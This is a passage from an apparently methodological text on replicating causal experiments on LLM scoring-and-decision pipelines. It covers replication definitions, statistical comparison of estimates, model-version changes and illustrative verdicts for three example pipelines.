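*What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) defines a replication as a study for which any outcome would count as evidence about an earlier finding. Agreement must raise confidence in the finding, and disagreement must lower it. If disagreement would only show where the finding stops applying, the study is a test of generalisability. The paper rejects the usual definition of replication as repeating a study's procedure to see whether the result recurs.

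By this definition, a replicator can use a different method. If the original team edited the score digit, the replicator could resample the scorer until it gives the same reports a different score. This is a replication if the replicator commits beforehand to treating an unchanged acceptance rate as evidence against the original finding. If the finding concerned only household goods, trying the original edit on claims about medicines would test generalisability.

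The boundary can move as researchers learn more. Otto Loewi showed with frog hearts that nerves signal through a chemical, but he and others later failed to repeat the result. Researchers eventually discovered that Loewi had used winter frogs, while the failed attempts used summer frogs, in which the effect is much harder to demonstrate. The apparent failures to replicate were therefore tests under different conditions.

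Daniël Lakens, in the textbook chapter *Replication Studies*, considers Nosek and Errington's definition too broad to be useful in practice, especially when a theory makes only vague predictions. He wants researchers to state which background conditions they assume matter. A written claim about a pipeline can include these conditions, for example by naming the decider's model version and prompt.

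Repeating the original edit repeats any fault in it, such as a log entry that reveals the change to the decider. But a replicator who uses a new method and finds nothing can't tell whether the original result was wrong or the new method failed. The psychologist Murray Sidman called using a new method a gamble, because if it finds nothing, the original experiment has to be redone anyway. The philosophical paper *Explicating Exact versus Conceptual Replication* argues that science needs both kinds of replication.

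A replicator with enough runs should therefore repeat the original test and then add a different one. Agreement between the two is especially convincing, and Hill gave weight to "similar results reached in quite different ways".

### Comparing the new estimate with the old one

A significant result in one study and a non-significant one in another may still be compatible. The direct comparison divides the difference between the estimates by its standard error:

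Z = (old estimate − new estimate) / √(old standard error² + new standard error²)

Suppose the original team tested pipeline C on 20 cases with one run per arm and reported an effect of 55 points, with a standard error of √(0.25/20), or 11.2 points. A replicator using 60 cases and five runs per arm gets 40 points, with a standard error of 5.4. The two effects differ by 15 points, and the standard error of that difference is 12.4, so Z = 15/12.4 = 1.2. This is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so chance could easily explain the difference.

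The original estimate may also be too high because researchers are more likely to publish large effects. *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size* (Simonsohn, 2013) gives an example with 20 people per group and a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Studies that reached significance would report an average effect of 0.78. A replicator who chose the sample size from that figure would recruit far too few people.

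When the original study is small, comparing it with a replication often can't show that the two results differ. In an example from *Replication Studies*, an original study with 30 people per group finds an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and a replication with 100 per group finds exactly zero. The difference is barely significant, at p = 0.048.

Another approach, from Simonsohn's *Small telescopes* (2015), is to test whether the replication rules out effects large enough for the original study to have detected. The threshold is the effect that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting, which is about 1.5 times that study's standard error. In the example with 20 cases, this is 17 points. If the replicator's 90% interval lies entirely below 17, the replication has failed. An interval from −5 to 30 would be uninformative. Simonsohn calculates that 2.5 times the original sample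 gives an 80% chance of an informative failure if there is no effect, so 50 cases would be enough here.

The 33% figure is arbitrary, as Lakens points out, and a smaller original study raises the threshold, which makes it easier to declare a replication failed. If the original team had used only five cases, the threshold would be 34 points. A new estimate of 20 points, with an interval from 11 to 29, would then count as a failed replication even though the whole interval is above the 10-point margin. A margin based on the smallest effect that matters avoids this problem.

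Two non-significant results do not amount to a successful replication of "no effect". Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Replication of null results* that researchers could almost always get two such results by making both studies small enough.

### When the model version has changed

Zhang and Yang compared older and newer versions of three language models that score research proposals. They found that a new version may shift all scores up or down, change the order of the proposals or stop distinguishing between them. Qwen 3.6 gave scores about 0.3 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5 did. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score but wrote a different justification for each one. Switching to it from the previous version replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%.

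If an update made pipeline A's scorer give every claim a 1, the effect of the evidence through the score would fall from 64 points to zero. Overwriting the score would still have an effect of 80 points, because the decider would be the same. A new decider could change both effects.

If the old models are still available, the replicator can test all four combinations of old and new scorer with old and new decider. If not, keeping everything except the models the same makes any difference easier to interpret. *Beyond End-to-End Success* repeated a Gemini 2.5 Flash experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same task, random seeds, order of runs, messages, limits, outcome and statistical test. If a new version gives a different result, the operator can't apply the claim about the old version to the current pipeline, although the result doesn't refute that claim.

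### The verdicts on pipelines A, B and C

The score predicts the decision equally well in all three pipelines, and if a missing score leads to rejection, all three also need a score to accept a case. The later tests distinguish the pipelines. The table gives the expected results, in percentage points, for 60 cases with five runs per arm. For the evidence columns, we assume that every case has a weak and a strong version and that the scorer's errors on the two versions are independent.

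| Pipeline | Effect of changing the score from 0 to 1 (90% interval) | Effect of the evidence through the score (90% interval) | Direct effect of the evidence | Justified sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 (76 to 84) | 64 (56 to 72) | 0 | "The score's value affects the decision, and the evidence acts mainly through it." |
| B | 0 (−5 to 5) | 0 (−5 to 5) | 100 | "Any average effect of the score's value is too small to matter." |
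| C | 40 (31 to 49) | 32 (23 to 41) | 50 | "The score's value affects the decision in about half of the cases, and some of the evidence acts through it." |

Because none of pipeline B's verdicts change, its intervals come from the exact form of the 3/n rule, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which gives an upper limit of 4.9% for 60 cases. Ruling out an effect of 10 points takes at least 29 cases, even if no verdict changes. The conclusion also depends on the positive control having worked.

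For pipeline C, five runs per arm also let the operator separate the cases where the decision changed with the score from those where it didn't. One run per arm couldn't do this reliably.

Sixty cases are too few to determine whether the score is the main influence in pipeline C. The direct effect is expected to be 18 points larger than the effect through the score, but the 90% interval for that difference runs from about 0 to 36. A test would need about 180 cases to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

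### Do artificial settings say anything about ordinary operation?

Critics can object that these experiments put pipelines in situations that rarely arise, such as every weak text getting a high score. Somov and colleagues suggest that a model may treat an edited checklist as an inconsistency in the prompt rather than as an instruction to follow.

The objection is right that an effect measured in one setting may not hold in another. But operators often want to know the effect of the same change the experiment makes, such as a reviewer correcting a score or a manufacturer finding a way to inflate it.

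An operator can also choose edits that produce only familiar combinations of score and text. In the example, the scorer gives the wrong score to 100 of 1,000 claims. Correcting only those scores makes them agree with the text, as the other 90% already do. The share of verdicts that match the text would rise from 82% to 90% in pipeline A and from 91% to 95% in pipeline C, and would stay at 100% in pipeline B. These changes measure how much the scorer's errors affect verdicts in ordinary use.

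Replaying one decision may still miss effects on later ones. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this problem in games between language models, where changing one move alters the history that shapes every later move. It combines tests of single outputs with experiments in which the game continues after the intervention. A pipeline that learns from its past verdicts needs a similar test over many claims.

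Sometimes the operator can't create a realistic combination or safely let the pipeline continue, for example because a verdict triggers an irreversible payment. The conclusion should then name the artificial setting, as in "with the payment system disconnected, changing the score from 0 to 1 raised acceptance by 40 points".
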